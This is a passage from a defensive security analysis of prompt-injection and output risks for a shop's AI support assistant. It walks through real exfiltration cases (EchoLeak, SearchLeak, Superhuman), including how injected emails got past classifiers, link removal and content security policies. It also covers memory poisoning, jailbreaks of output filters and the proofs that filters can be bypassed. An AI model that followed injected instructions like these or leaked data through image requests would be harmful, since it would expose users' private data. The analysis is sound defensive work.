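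The order tool's code must take the customer's identity from her login, not from anything the model writes. The shop should also restrict the tool's database account so that a mistake in the code doesn't expose every order. An injected instruction can then bring only the current customer's details into the conversation, which is tolerable as long as the controls at the exits stop those details from leaving. If people could identify themselves by typing an order number into the chat, the code would be relying on an untrusted source for their identity.

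Displaying replies as plain text stops them from leaking data to outsiders, provided they appear only in the shop's chat window. The window must not turn web addresses into links or fetch anything. This resembles the output sanitisation in MATRA's example but is simpler, because the code doesn't have to decide which addresses contain hidden data.

No similar rule exists for misleading advice. In the variant of the warranty attack, the model's reply directs the customer to confirm her card number on the fake site. Even if the shop removes links, the reply can still include the site's name, and the customer can type it in. To block the reply, a filter would have to detect that the warranty is false, and no simple property distinguishes honest replies from dishonest ones. The worst outcome depends on what the customer does next, and the shop can't limit that in code the way it limits refunds.

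FIDES doesn't solve this either, because Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as having no consequences and don't apply the rules to those replies. In one of their tests, injected text told the model to recommend a particular place as "incredibly gorgeous". They didn't count such attacks as successful because the attacks changed no tool call and leaked nothing. They note that the text keeps its untrusted label, which an application could show to the user or use to block the reply. The shop could mark the warranty answer as coming from the attached form, but a customer who trusted the form might still believe the answer.

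The shop can reduce the problem by having ordinary code fill in the most important facts, such as the returns address and the refund amount, from its records. The model could still contradict them in its own sentences. One control for each read-only tool is enough for six of the nine pairs. For the other three, which end in the displayed reply, the analyst can ignore leaks, but she still has to estimate how much harm a misleading answer could do.

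## Whether text output is harmless

Text output causes harm only if the program that displays it, another program that receives it later, or the person reading it acts on it. Each may need a different control.

### How displaying an image can leak data

The leak that MATRA found in Telegram can also occur in a web browser. If the model's reply includes an image whose address points to the attacker's server and contains private data, the browser sends that data to the server when it requests the image. Microsoft (2025) points out that this requires no action from the user. At the shop, the customer might see a broken image in the reply after her postcode has already reached the attacker's server.

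*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that instead required the user to click a link. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into the link, in characters the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the Copilot vulnerability from 2025 with the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711, needed no click. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email, and one email was all the attacker had to supply. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how his team at the security firm Aim made the attack work:

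1. The attacker sends a long email divided into sections on ordinary office topics, such as leave of absence. Each section repeats the hostile instructions, so Copilot's search is likely to retrieve the email for many different questions.
2. An employee asks Copilot about one of these topics. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and gives them all to the model.
3. Following the instructions, the model picks out the most sensitive information it has been given and adds it to the address of an image.
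4. Copilot displays the reply, the employee's browser requests the image, and the information reaches the attacker's server.

Microsoft had four safeguards that might have stopped the attack or exposed it.

| Safeguard | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile instructions from reaching the model | The email addressed its instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI |
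| Link removal | Delete outside links and images from replies | It missed a variant of Markdown that puts the address in a separate part of the text |
| Content security policy | Let the browser load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address it received |
| Source references | Show which documents an answer used | The email told the reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

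The classifier had to judge wording, so its failure is unsurprising. The failures of link removal and the content security policy are more instructive, because both follow fixed rules that persuasive wording can't change. They failed because they checked the wrong property. Link removal matched only one link notation, but the browser accepted several. The policy checked only which server received the request first, and that server passed the request on, which leaked the data.

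Aim reported the problem in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date Microsoft's full fix to May and the public announcement to 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral, working from public information, report that Copilot now strips images and the variant links from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some answers. Stripping incoming links would not be enough by itself, since an attacker could describe an address in words and have the model assemble it.

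Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). An analyst who had filed the path under "displayed text" would probably have scored it far lower than either.

### Similar leaks in 2026

In January 2026, Willison described a leak from Superhuman AI, an email assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in one malicious email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others to the attacker. The app's content security policy allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Google Forms stores data sent in an image request, so the attacker only had to create a form to collect the emails. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the problem.

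Copilot had another such leak in June. Varonis found a chain of three flaws, which it named SearchLeak, in the version of Copilot that searches a company's files and mail. The victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link containing a request for Copilot to search for particular data. SC Media explains that an image in the reply could then load while the text was still arriving. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, relayed the image request, which got it past the content security policy. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the problem on its servers and that Varonis demonstrated the attack but did not observe anyone using it.

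In all three cases, the data left through a service on the approved list (Teams, Google Forms or Bing). A list of trusted sites therefore fails for images much as it does for web addresses, so Safe Url checks exact addresses instead.

Some suppliers haven't closed the basic route. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* describes an image leak in HuggingChat, an app for talking to various models. PromptArmor reported the leak on 1 December 2025 and published its findings after getting no response. Checkmarx, another security firm, demonstrated the same kind of leak in Microsoft's Copilot Chat and reports that Microsoft didn't commit to fixing it because it didn't consider the leak a vulnerability. A shop that buys its chat window from a supplier should test the window for this leak.

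### Does turning off automatic fetching solve the problem?

Defenders reply that these leaks are a reason to change the chat window but don't require tracing each path. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails however the model behaves. It prefers deterministic defences where they exist. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that technique and looked for variants, including some untrusted links. That search missed at least one variant, SearchLeak, which came to light about a year after Microsoft published this account.

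Gemini does not display external images, according to a Google statement quoted by Checkmarx, so EchoLeak's route doesn't apply to it. GitHub's 2024 fix for its coding assistant was narrower and only stopped the assistant from displaying images from untrusted domains (Willison, 2024). GitHub must still maintain a list of trusted domains, and the leak would reopen if even one of them relayed requests to other servers.

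Reddy and Gujral compared eight defences without testing them. They expected that strict limits on what the browser may request would stop a leak like EchoLeak, but did not expect labels that separate trusted from untrusted text in the prompt, or checks on the reply's format, to do so.

The defenders are right that this group of paths can stay under one control, provided that control bans requests to any address the model wrote, rather than allowing requests to a list of approved sites. The shop could still show pictures, because the model could supply a product number and ordinary code could look up the matching photograph on the shop's own server.

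The ban has to apply everywhere the text appears, which is difficult. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that in November 2026, researchers got chat data out of ChatGPT despite Lockdown Mode, with no action by the user. They used a flaw, since patched, in the feature that previews web pages inside ChatGPT. Link previews in messaging apps are another weak point. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio as affected.

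The ban also doesn't affect requests the agent makes itself. In an attack called ShadowLeak, a hostile email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool open a web address containing data from the user's inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might show no trace of it. At the shop, this path would end in the web page tool, which the analyst already lists individually.

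### When another program uses the text

A reply often goes somewhere other than the screen. The shop may save it, show it to staff, or copy part of it into a database. OWASP's list of the main risks in language model applications includes "Improper Output Handling" (called "Insecure Output Handling" in the 2023 edition), which covers programs that accept a model's output without adequate checks. Reddy and Gujral put EchoLeak's outside link and its use of the Teams service under this heading. They advise developers to treat output as untrusted until code has checked it, whether it will appear on a screen, enter another system or trigger a network request.

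Suppose the shop's staff can read past conversations on an internal web page. Hidden text in an attachment makes the model include web code in its reply. The customer's window shows only plain text, so she sees the code as a line of odd symbols. But the staff page inserts the reply directly into its own code. When an employee opens the conversation, the employee's browser runs the attacker's code. That code may then be able to do anything on the page that the employee can.

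Escaping reliably prevents this by converting the symbols that mark code into symbols the browser only displays. If a program copies a returns reference from the reply into a database command, parameterised queries give the same protection. With these fixes in place, the analyst can keep the paths in the group without knowing how an attacker might have produced the reply, but she still has to find every program that receives it.

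These fixes work because browsers and databases can keep data separate from commands. Language models can't, so escaping doesn't help if the text is passed to another model, or back to the same model a week later.

Microsoft's security researchers have found companies exploiting this through assistants' memories. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that open an AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks the assistant to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor gets a harmless-looking summary, but the assistant may also store a note that affects its later answers. Examining web addresses in email traffic over 60 days, the researchers found 50 such requests from 31 companies. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and several of the requests came from health and finance sites.

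Microsoft counted attempts, not people who received biased advice. It reports that the technique's success varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of serious harm, such as a firm ruined by a cryptocurrency investment, are hypothetical. Memory can also help an attacker steal data. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch, a chain of Copilot flaws Microsoft has since patched, used lasting changes to the assistant's memory.

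The shop's analyst already lists the tool that writes to memory individually, but she could still miss text that enters memory without it. If the shop saves every conversation so that the assistant can pick up where a customer left off, the model will read its displayed replies again when the customer returns and could follow an instruction in them. A handover to a second agent can have the same effect within minutes, as in ATAG's test on an email application.

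*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents and classifies memory attacks and attacks between agents separately from ordinary prompt injection. The researchers stress that an attacker may insert text at one time and place and have it take effect at another. A test that ends with the conversation would miss such an attack. Many recommended defences also have little evidence behind them. They found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 of these (42 per cent) had been directly assessed.

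If a model will read the reply again, the analyst should list the path separately, count the saved conversation as a new source, and check which tools its text could affect. Alternatively, the shop could save only what ordinary code can fill in, such as the order number, the date and a topic from a fixed list. The assistant would have less information about past conversations, but an attacker could no longer use the saved record to give it instructions.

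### When a person believes the text

Security researchers often exclude attacks that only change what a model tells its user. Truong-Le and colleagues counted an attack only if it had, or aimed at, a security-relevant effect beyond an undesirable text response. Microsoft calls an injection a vulnerability if it has a security impact, such as data theft or unintended actions. These limits are sensible for work on computer security, but because of them, such work offers little evidence that misleading replies are harmless.

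*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. The first three measured how far a conversation changed people's views on an issue, compared with a control conversation. The AI systems competed against laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and professional canvassers. The human experts could prepare in advance, and many competed for cash prizes.

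AI changed people's views by about 14 percentage points on average in the first two experiments. It was more persuasive than every group of humans, including debaters the researchers had coached with a tool for practising against it. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
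|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Debaters without coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |

AI's advantage probably came from the amount of information it provided. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

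In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control conversation, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The effects faded over the following months. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect when participants made a new decision roughly four and a half months later. This fading wouldn't hinder an attacker who wants a card number within 24 hours.

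These experiments differ from an attack on the shop in important ways. The participants had volunteered for a study, the conversations about issues lasted a median of 14 minutes, and giving away 20 pence is a smaller step than typing a card number into an unfamiliar site. Nobody tested a false warranty in a shop's chat window. People rarely noticed false claims, which is the most important finding for the shop because its customers would have to notice them to protect themselves. Limiting the assistant to short replies might make it less persuasive in general, but the warranty attack needs only one false sentence.

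A support chatbot's wrong advice caused real harm, without any attack, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case decided by a Canadian tribunal. After his grandmother died, a man asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. The reply included a link to the correct policy, but this didn't prevent the misunderstanding. The airline refused his claim because its policy didn't allow refunds after purchase in this way, and the tribunal ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

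The case shows that a false answer can cost both the customer and the shop money, and an analyst might overlook the shop as a victim. A dishonest customer could try to coax the assistant into promising a large discount and then hold the shop to it. A tribunal might well treat a deliberate trick differently from an honest mistake, but the shop would still have to contest the claim.

An attacker may also exploit users' trust in the chat window to make a link more convincing. In May 2026, The Hacker News reported a flaw called ChatGPhish, found by Permiso Security. When ChatGPT summarised a web page, it automatically fetched the page's images and displayed the page's links in its reply. Turning off images and links would prevent the automatic requests and leave users no link to click, but the reply could still contain false advice.

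Changing the display doesn't make the group analysis cover misleading replies, so they should be taken out of the group. Dangerous technical information is a separate case that depends on output filters. The analyst can save time by sorting misleading replies by what they claim instead of how the hostile text arrived, because a false request for card details does the same harm whether that text came from a PDF or a web page. She might study false payment requests, false refund promises, and unsafe advice about a faulty kettle.

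### A test for non-action output

The analyst can decide whether an output is truly non-action by asking three questions about each place where it ends up:

1. **Does any program send a request because of what the text contains?** If so, she should remove that ability and test again.
2. **Does another program or model use the text?** If a browser or database uses it, escaping or parameterised queries may be enough. If a model reads it, she should list it as a source.
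3. **Could someone suffer a serious loss by believing it?** If so, she should itemise that harm.

An output belongs under a single control only if the answer to all three questions is no, either at once or after a fix. The first question is easy to test. The analyst can put the address of an image on one of the shop's own servers into a test reply, then watch that server for requests. She should try the address both as an image and as a link, and keep watching while the reply is still arriving, because that was when SearchLeak's image took effect. A request proves that something fetches addresses from replies. The absence of a request is weaker evidence that nothing does, since an address written in a different notation might still be fetched.

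The table applies the test to the support assistant, assuming that the shop saves conversations and lets staff read them.

| Where the text goes | Sends a request? | Used by another program or model? | Serious loss if believed? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of a fixed message, such as "We have received your form" | No | No | No | Cover with one control |
| Free-text reply in the plain-text chat window | No | No | Yes | One control for leaks; itemise misleading claims |
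| Same reply on the staff page | Only if the page loads images or runs code | Yes, a browser | Perhaps, if staff act on it | Escape the text, then test again |
| Same reply in a saved conversation | No | Yes, the model | Yes, if it changes later answers | List as a source |

The fixed message passes because the model only chooses it and can't change its wording. An attacker could still make the assistant choose the wrong message, so the shop should not include promises or payment details in the set of messages.

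With the refund limits in place, the analyst had planned to itemise nine pairs. She now adds two items for the displayed reply: false claims that harm customers, and false promises that cost the shop money. Her sixteen hours allow about 87 minutes for each of the eleven, down from 107. If the shop saved conversations for the model to reread, analysing them would take more of that time, because the saved text could reach all four of the sinks she itemises.

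## How well output filters hold against adaptive attackers

Developers use output filters to block or alter text that does harm through its meaning, such as a request for card details or instructions for making a nerve agent. Whether one filter can cover every path to such text depends on how well it performs against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response.

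### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filters apply fixed rules, such as blocking any reply that contains a sixteen-digit number or a phrase from a list. Ordinary code can check these rules exactly and with very little computation. But a rule catches only what its author thought of, and a false promise about a warranty, for example, doesn't have to contain any particular word.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it.

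A developer can also have a second language model judge each reply against written instructions. The shop could ask it whether a reply requests payment details, and could change the question the next day without training anything. Such a judge usually costs more to run, and an attacker who can fool one language model may also fool another.

Some newer products combine a classifier's score with a judge's flexibility. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* describes one of them, Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral. The operator writes a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the system turns the model's probability of answering "yes" into a score between 0 and 1. On standard text tests, Shieldstral's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.9 per cent, level with the best of the ten models compared.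 If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss about 15 per cent of the harmful texts. The tests use fixed texts, so they don't measure how well it holds against attackers who adapt.

### Misses and false alarms

Two rates describe a filter's mistakes:

- miss rate = harmful outputs let through ÷ all harmful outputs
- false alarm rate = harmless outputs blocked ÷ all harmless outputs

Lowering a filter's threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. A filter that blocked every reply would have a miss rate of zero, so neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone.

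Even a low false alarm rate can be a nuisance, because most traffic is harmless. Suppose the support assistant sends 10,000 replies a day, two of them harmful. A filter with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would block about 100 harmless replies. If it also blocked both harmful ones, an employee reviewing the blocked replies would find two harmful replies among roughly 102.

### What retries do to a low miss rate

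An attacker can usually try more than once. If a filter misses 1 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all of 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At least one therefore gets through in about 63 per cent of such series. For a miss rate m and n attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Miss rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
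|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A tenfold better filter gives the same protection against ten times as many attempts. This matters because software can make thousands of attempts cheaply.

In large tests too, any single attempt is unlikely to succeed, but attackers eventually get through. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models. About 62,000 attempts (3.4 per cent) produced harmful behaviour, and every model failed at least once.

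OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that accounts for retries by passing the model only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. In a separate test of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, at least one in a series of 100 would succeed about 19 per cent of the time against Astra and 98 per cent against the older model. These figures describe the models' own resistance, without any filter, but the same calculation applies to filters.

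Real attempts are not independent. A filter usually gives the same result when the same text is sent again, and it often blocks small variations on a text it has blocked. If all of a filter's misses came from one blind spot, an attacker whose attempts never reached it would keep failing. In the extreme case, where all 100 attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of any success is 1 per cent, the same as for a single attempt.

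An adaptive attacker, however, learns from each refusal, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse and share it, and the filter may miss it nearly every time until someone updates the filter. The operator can limit the number of attempts by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger alarms, although this helps less if new accounts are free. The 63 per cent figure shows why a 1 per cent miss rate is not reassuring, but it doesn't predict how long a particular filter will last.

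### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get a model to produce content its makers forbid. In their original evaluations, attacks on most of the defences had success rates near zero.

The researchers used automated methods that proposed an attack, observed the result and refined the attack. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

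Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a prompt, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers compared people with their automated search on some of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of these, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

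Four of the 12 defences were filters. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 per cent of the time against PIGuard. The automated attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a shop's customer normally couldn't. But people in the competition produced 123 successful injections under the strictest filter setting.

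These results are only indirect evidence about output filters, because the filters Nasr and colleagues tested mainly look for hostile instructions in the text a model reads, while an output filter looks for harmful content in the text the model writes. How far the results carry over depends on the content. Many of the successful injections looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of honest text. A filter for false warranty promises would have the same problem. But useful instructions for a weapon have to contain technical details in some form, which gives a filter more to detect.

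Nasr and colleagues also found that combining several filters did not solve the problem. They still recommend using them as one part of a defence, because filters are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers for the narrow task of stopping its models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most questions in a field. A novice would need many reliable answers to make such a weapon, so a trick that unlocks one answer is less dangerous than one that unlocks nearly all.

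*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original system. The researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate training examples from this list, then trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the protected model's replies. The reply classifier updated its score with every word fragment, so the system could cut off a reply partway through.

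Anthropic invited 405 people to break an early version, offering up to $15,000 for extracting answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, no report answered all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The early version, which had the best result against human attackers, also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then trained a less restrictive version and tested it with automated attacks. The new version refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent.

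One participant seemed to have succeeded completely, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software that let up to 128 tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the reply. As with EchoLeak, content got past a check that its designers expected to stop it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to this design. Further testing had shown that attackers could get past the older system by splitting up harmful content or by disguising replies so that they made sense only alongside the request. The new system therefore reads the request and the reply together. To save compute, it first applies a lightweight linear probe to signals inside the model as it writes, and only about 5.5 per cent of traffic goes on to a more compute-intensive classifier.

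The researchers tested four designs against human attackers. They counted a method as a high-risk bypass if it extracted answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Added computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
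| Request and reply read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk bypass took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in security over the older design is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average, and there would have been one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the tests. Refusals fell from the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025 to 0.05 per cent, but most of this improvement can't be due to the final design, because the older one refused only 0.073 per cent of requests in the same comparison.

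According to a footnote, none of the paid participants found a universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a long test finds a jailbreak therefore depends partly on who does the testing, which is a further reason for caution.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why adding filters only sometimes helps. Two filters that each miss 1 per cent of attacks will together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one in 100 if they make the same mistakes. In the team's tests, two separate classifiers tended to make similar mistakes. The probe's mistakes were less like a classifier's, so combining the two gave the best protection. A company that buys two similar filters from different suppliers may gain very little from the second.

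### Results from the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic paid for the tests of its own product, so outside results carry extra weight. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, announced a fully automated attack that succeeded against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Human testers had previously spent over 3,700 hours attacking Constitutional Classifiers, with only one complete success.

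AISI's other tests mostly cover a model's safeguards together, including its training to refuse. AISI reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It also found that the time experts needed to find a biological misuse jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's attack team, says the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

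Davies also reports that safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, while those against other harmful content took about ten minutes. More capable models were not much harder to break, so he attributes the improvement to engineering investment. Strong protection in one field is therefore weak evidence of protection in another, and a shop shouldn't assume that a model's weapons safeguards will also catch a false warranty promise.

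The pattern continued in 2026. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security firm Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reportedly reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks.

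### What the proofs rule out

Several theoretical results suggest that no filter will be complete. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with filters that judge computer code by what it does. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. The researchers point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the practical problem is still hard.

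Their next argument covers text of limited length. It requires that a filter which forbids a text must also forbid any disguised version that the recipient can decode. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others.
2. For any permitted text, there is a code that turns some forbidden text into it.
3. The model can apply any code the user describes, and the user may know how to reverse it.
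4. The permitted text might therefore be a forbidden one in disguise, so the filter must forbid it.
5. The same applies to every permitted text, so the filter can't permit some texts and forbid others. It has to permit everything or nothing.

The proof assumes that the model applies codes without mistakes and that the filter sees only the reply. Existing models make mistakes, although tools for running code help them. The proof also allows codes that an attacker couldn't realistically choose. For example, to choose a code that turns a weapon recipe into a particular friendly greeting, an attacker would already need to know the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would have to use more general disguises.

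Disguise can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions while following the formats of two known attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one format and 49 per cent with the other. They worry that attackers will find formats that reduce accuracy less.

Splitting a request is harder to counter. Glukhov and colleagues describe an attacker who asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and puts them together afterwards. Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can have ordinary uses. Improving the filter would not help, because no single reply is harmful. The argument assumes that the attacker knows how the pieces fit together or can learn it from the model, which is much more likely for an expert than for a novice.

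*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reaches a related conclusion using standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that some problems take impractically long to solve without a key. Under those assumptions, in some settings no efficient filter can determine whether an output is harmful, even if the prompt seemed safe. The result applies to filters that run in a reasonable time, as any filter in a live product must. It shows that hard cases exist, but not that attackers will often be able to use them.

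A 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the AI to disregard them (Help Net Security, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, 2026). The proof doesn't show how to find that prompt. Vassilev aims to make finding one take more resources than attackers have, through constant testing, regular updates and preparation for the attacks that still succeed.

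### How much a good filter costs an attacker

Defenders can therefore accept the proofs and still argue that a narrow, well-resourced filter is worth having. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It used more than 60 publicly documented techniques to build 1,500 attacks, which it ran against each of four models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

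This difference would matter to a lone amateur, but $14,200 is a small sum for a criminal group or a government. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, since a skilled attacker could use techniques that aren't public. It also points out that someone refused by one model can turn to a weaker one. A strong filter therefore does more to protect its own system than to keep the information from an attacker.

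Getting past an output filter takes effort mainly from whoever finds the jailbreak. Others can copy it with almost no effort until the developer responds, so a filter that nobody updates will lose much of its value after the first successful jailbreak.

A single missed attack can have serious consequences for a developer, as happened with Claude Fable 5. According to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak shortly after the model's launch, and the US government imposed export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown. Willison quotes Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic restored the model with an updated classifier that it says blocks this exploit more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure measures success against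 one known attack, and Nasr and colleagues found that such figures are a poor guide to how well a defence handles new ones.

Very strict filters also hinder honest users. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks may sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Such interruptions are easier to justify for questions about cyberattacks than for questions about everyday topics.

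### Which harmful texts one filter can cover

An attacker who keeps trying may well get something past an output filter, so the harm from a single miss decides whether one filter can cover all the paths to a given kind of text. It can if the harm is small, because an occasional miss is then tolerable. If the harm is severe, the filter fails the condition that the worst remaining outcome must be tolerable, however well it performs on average.

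The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction in a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale scores severity and likelihood separately. The most important component is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. The draft is open for comment, and the forum advises against relying on it yet.

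The table applies this reasoning to the support assistant. The costs are judgements about an invented shop.

| Harmful text | Likely cost of one miss | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Rude or off-topic reply | An apology | One filter |
| Wrong return date | A late parcel or an extra refund | Code fills in the date, with a filter as a backup |
| Request for card details | A customer's savings | Itemise |
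| Useful instructions for a weapon | Possibly many lives | Itemise |

A model doesn't need a sensitive tool to give out weapons information, so an analyst who sorted attack paths only by tool would group this one with rude replies. Listing it separately means studying each dangerous subject on its own, since a model may know far more about one than another, and using controls that don't all fail together. These could include a dedicated classifier, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and monitoring across conversations for requests that are harmful only in combination. Glukhov and colleagues likewise recommend controlling access and monitoring users, as security engineers do with other problems they can't fully solve. OpenAI reports that it has improved how its safeguards for Astra handle information across conversations.

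The company that makes the model has to do most of this work, because a shop can't train a weapons classifier or safely test one. The shop can choose a model with strong results in independent tests and restrict its assistant to orders, deliveries and products. A model with few known jailbreaks is a better choice even if the shop's customers never ask about anything dangerous. If the analyst adds these checks to her list as a twelfth item, she has 80 minutes per item.

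## Whether low-ranked paths combine into severe ones

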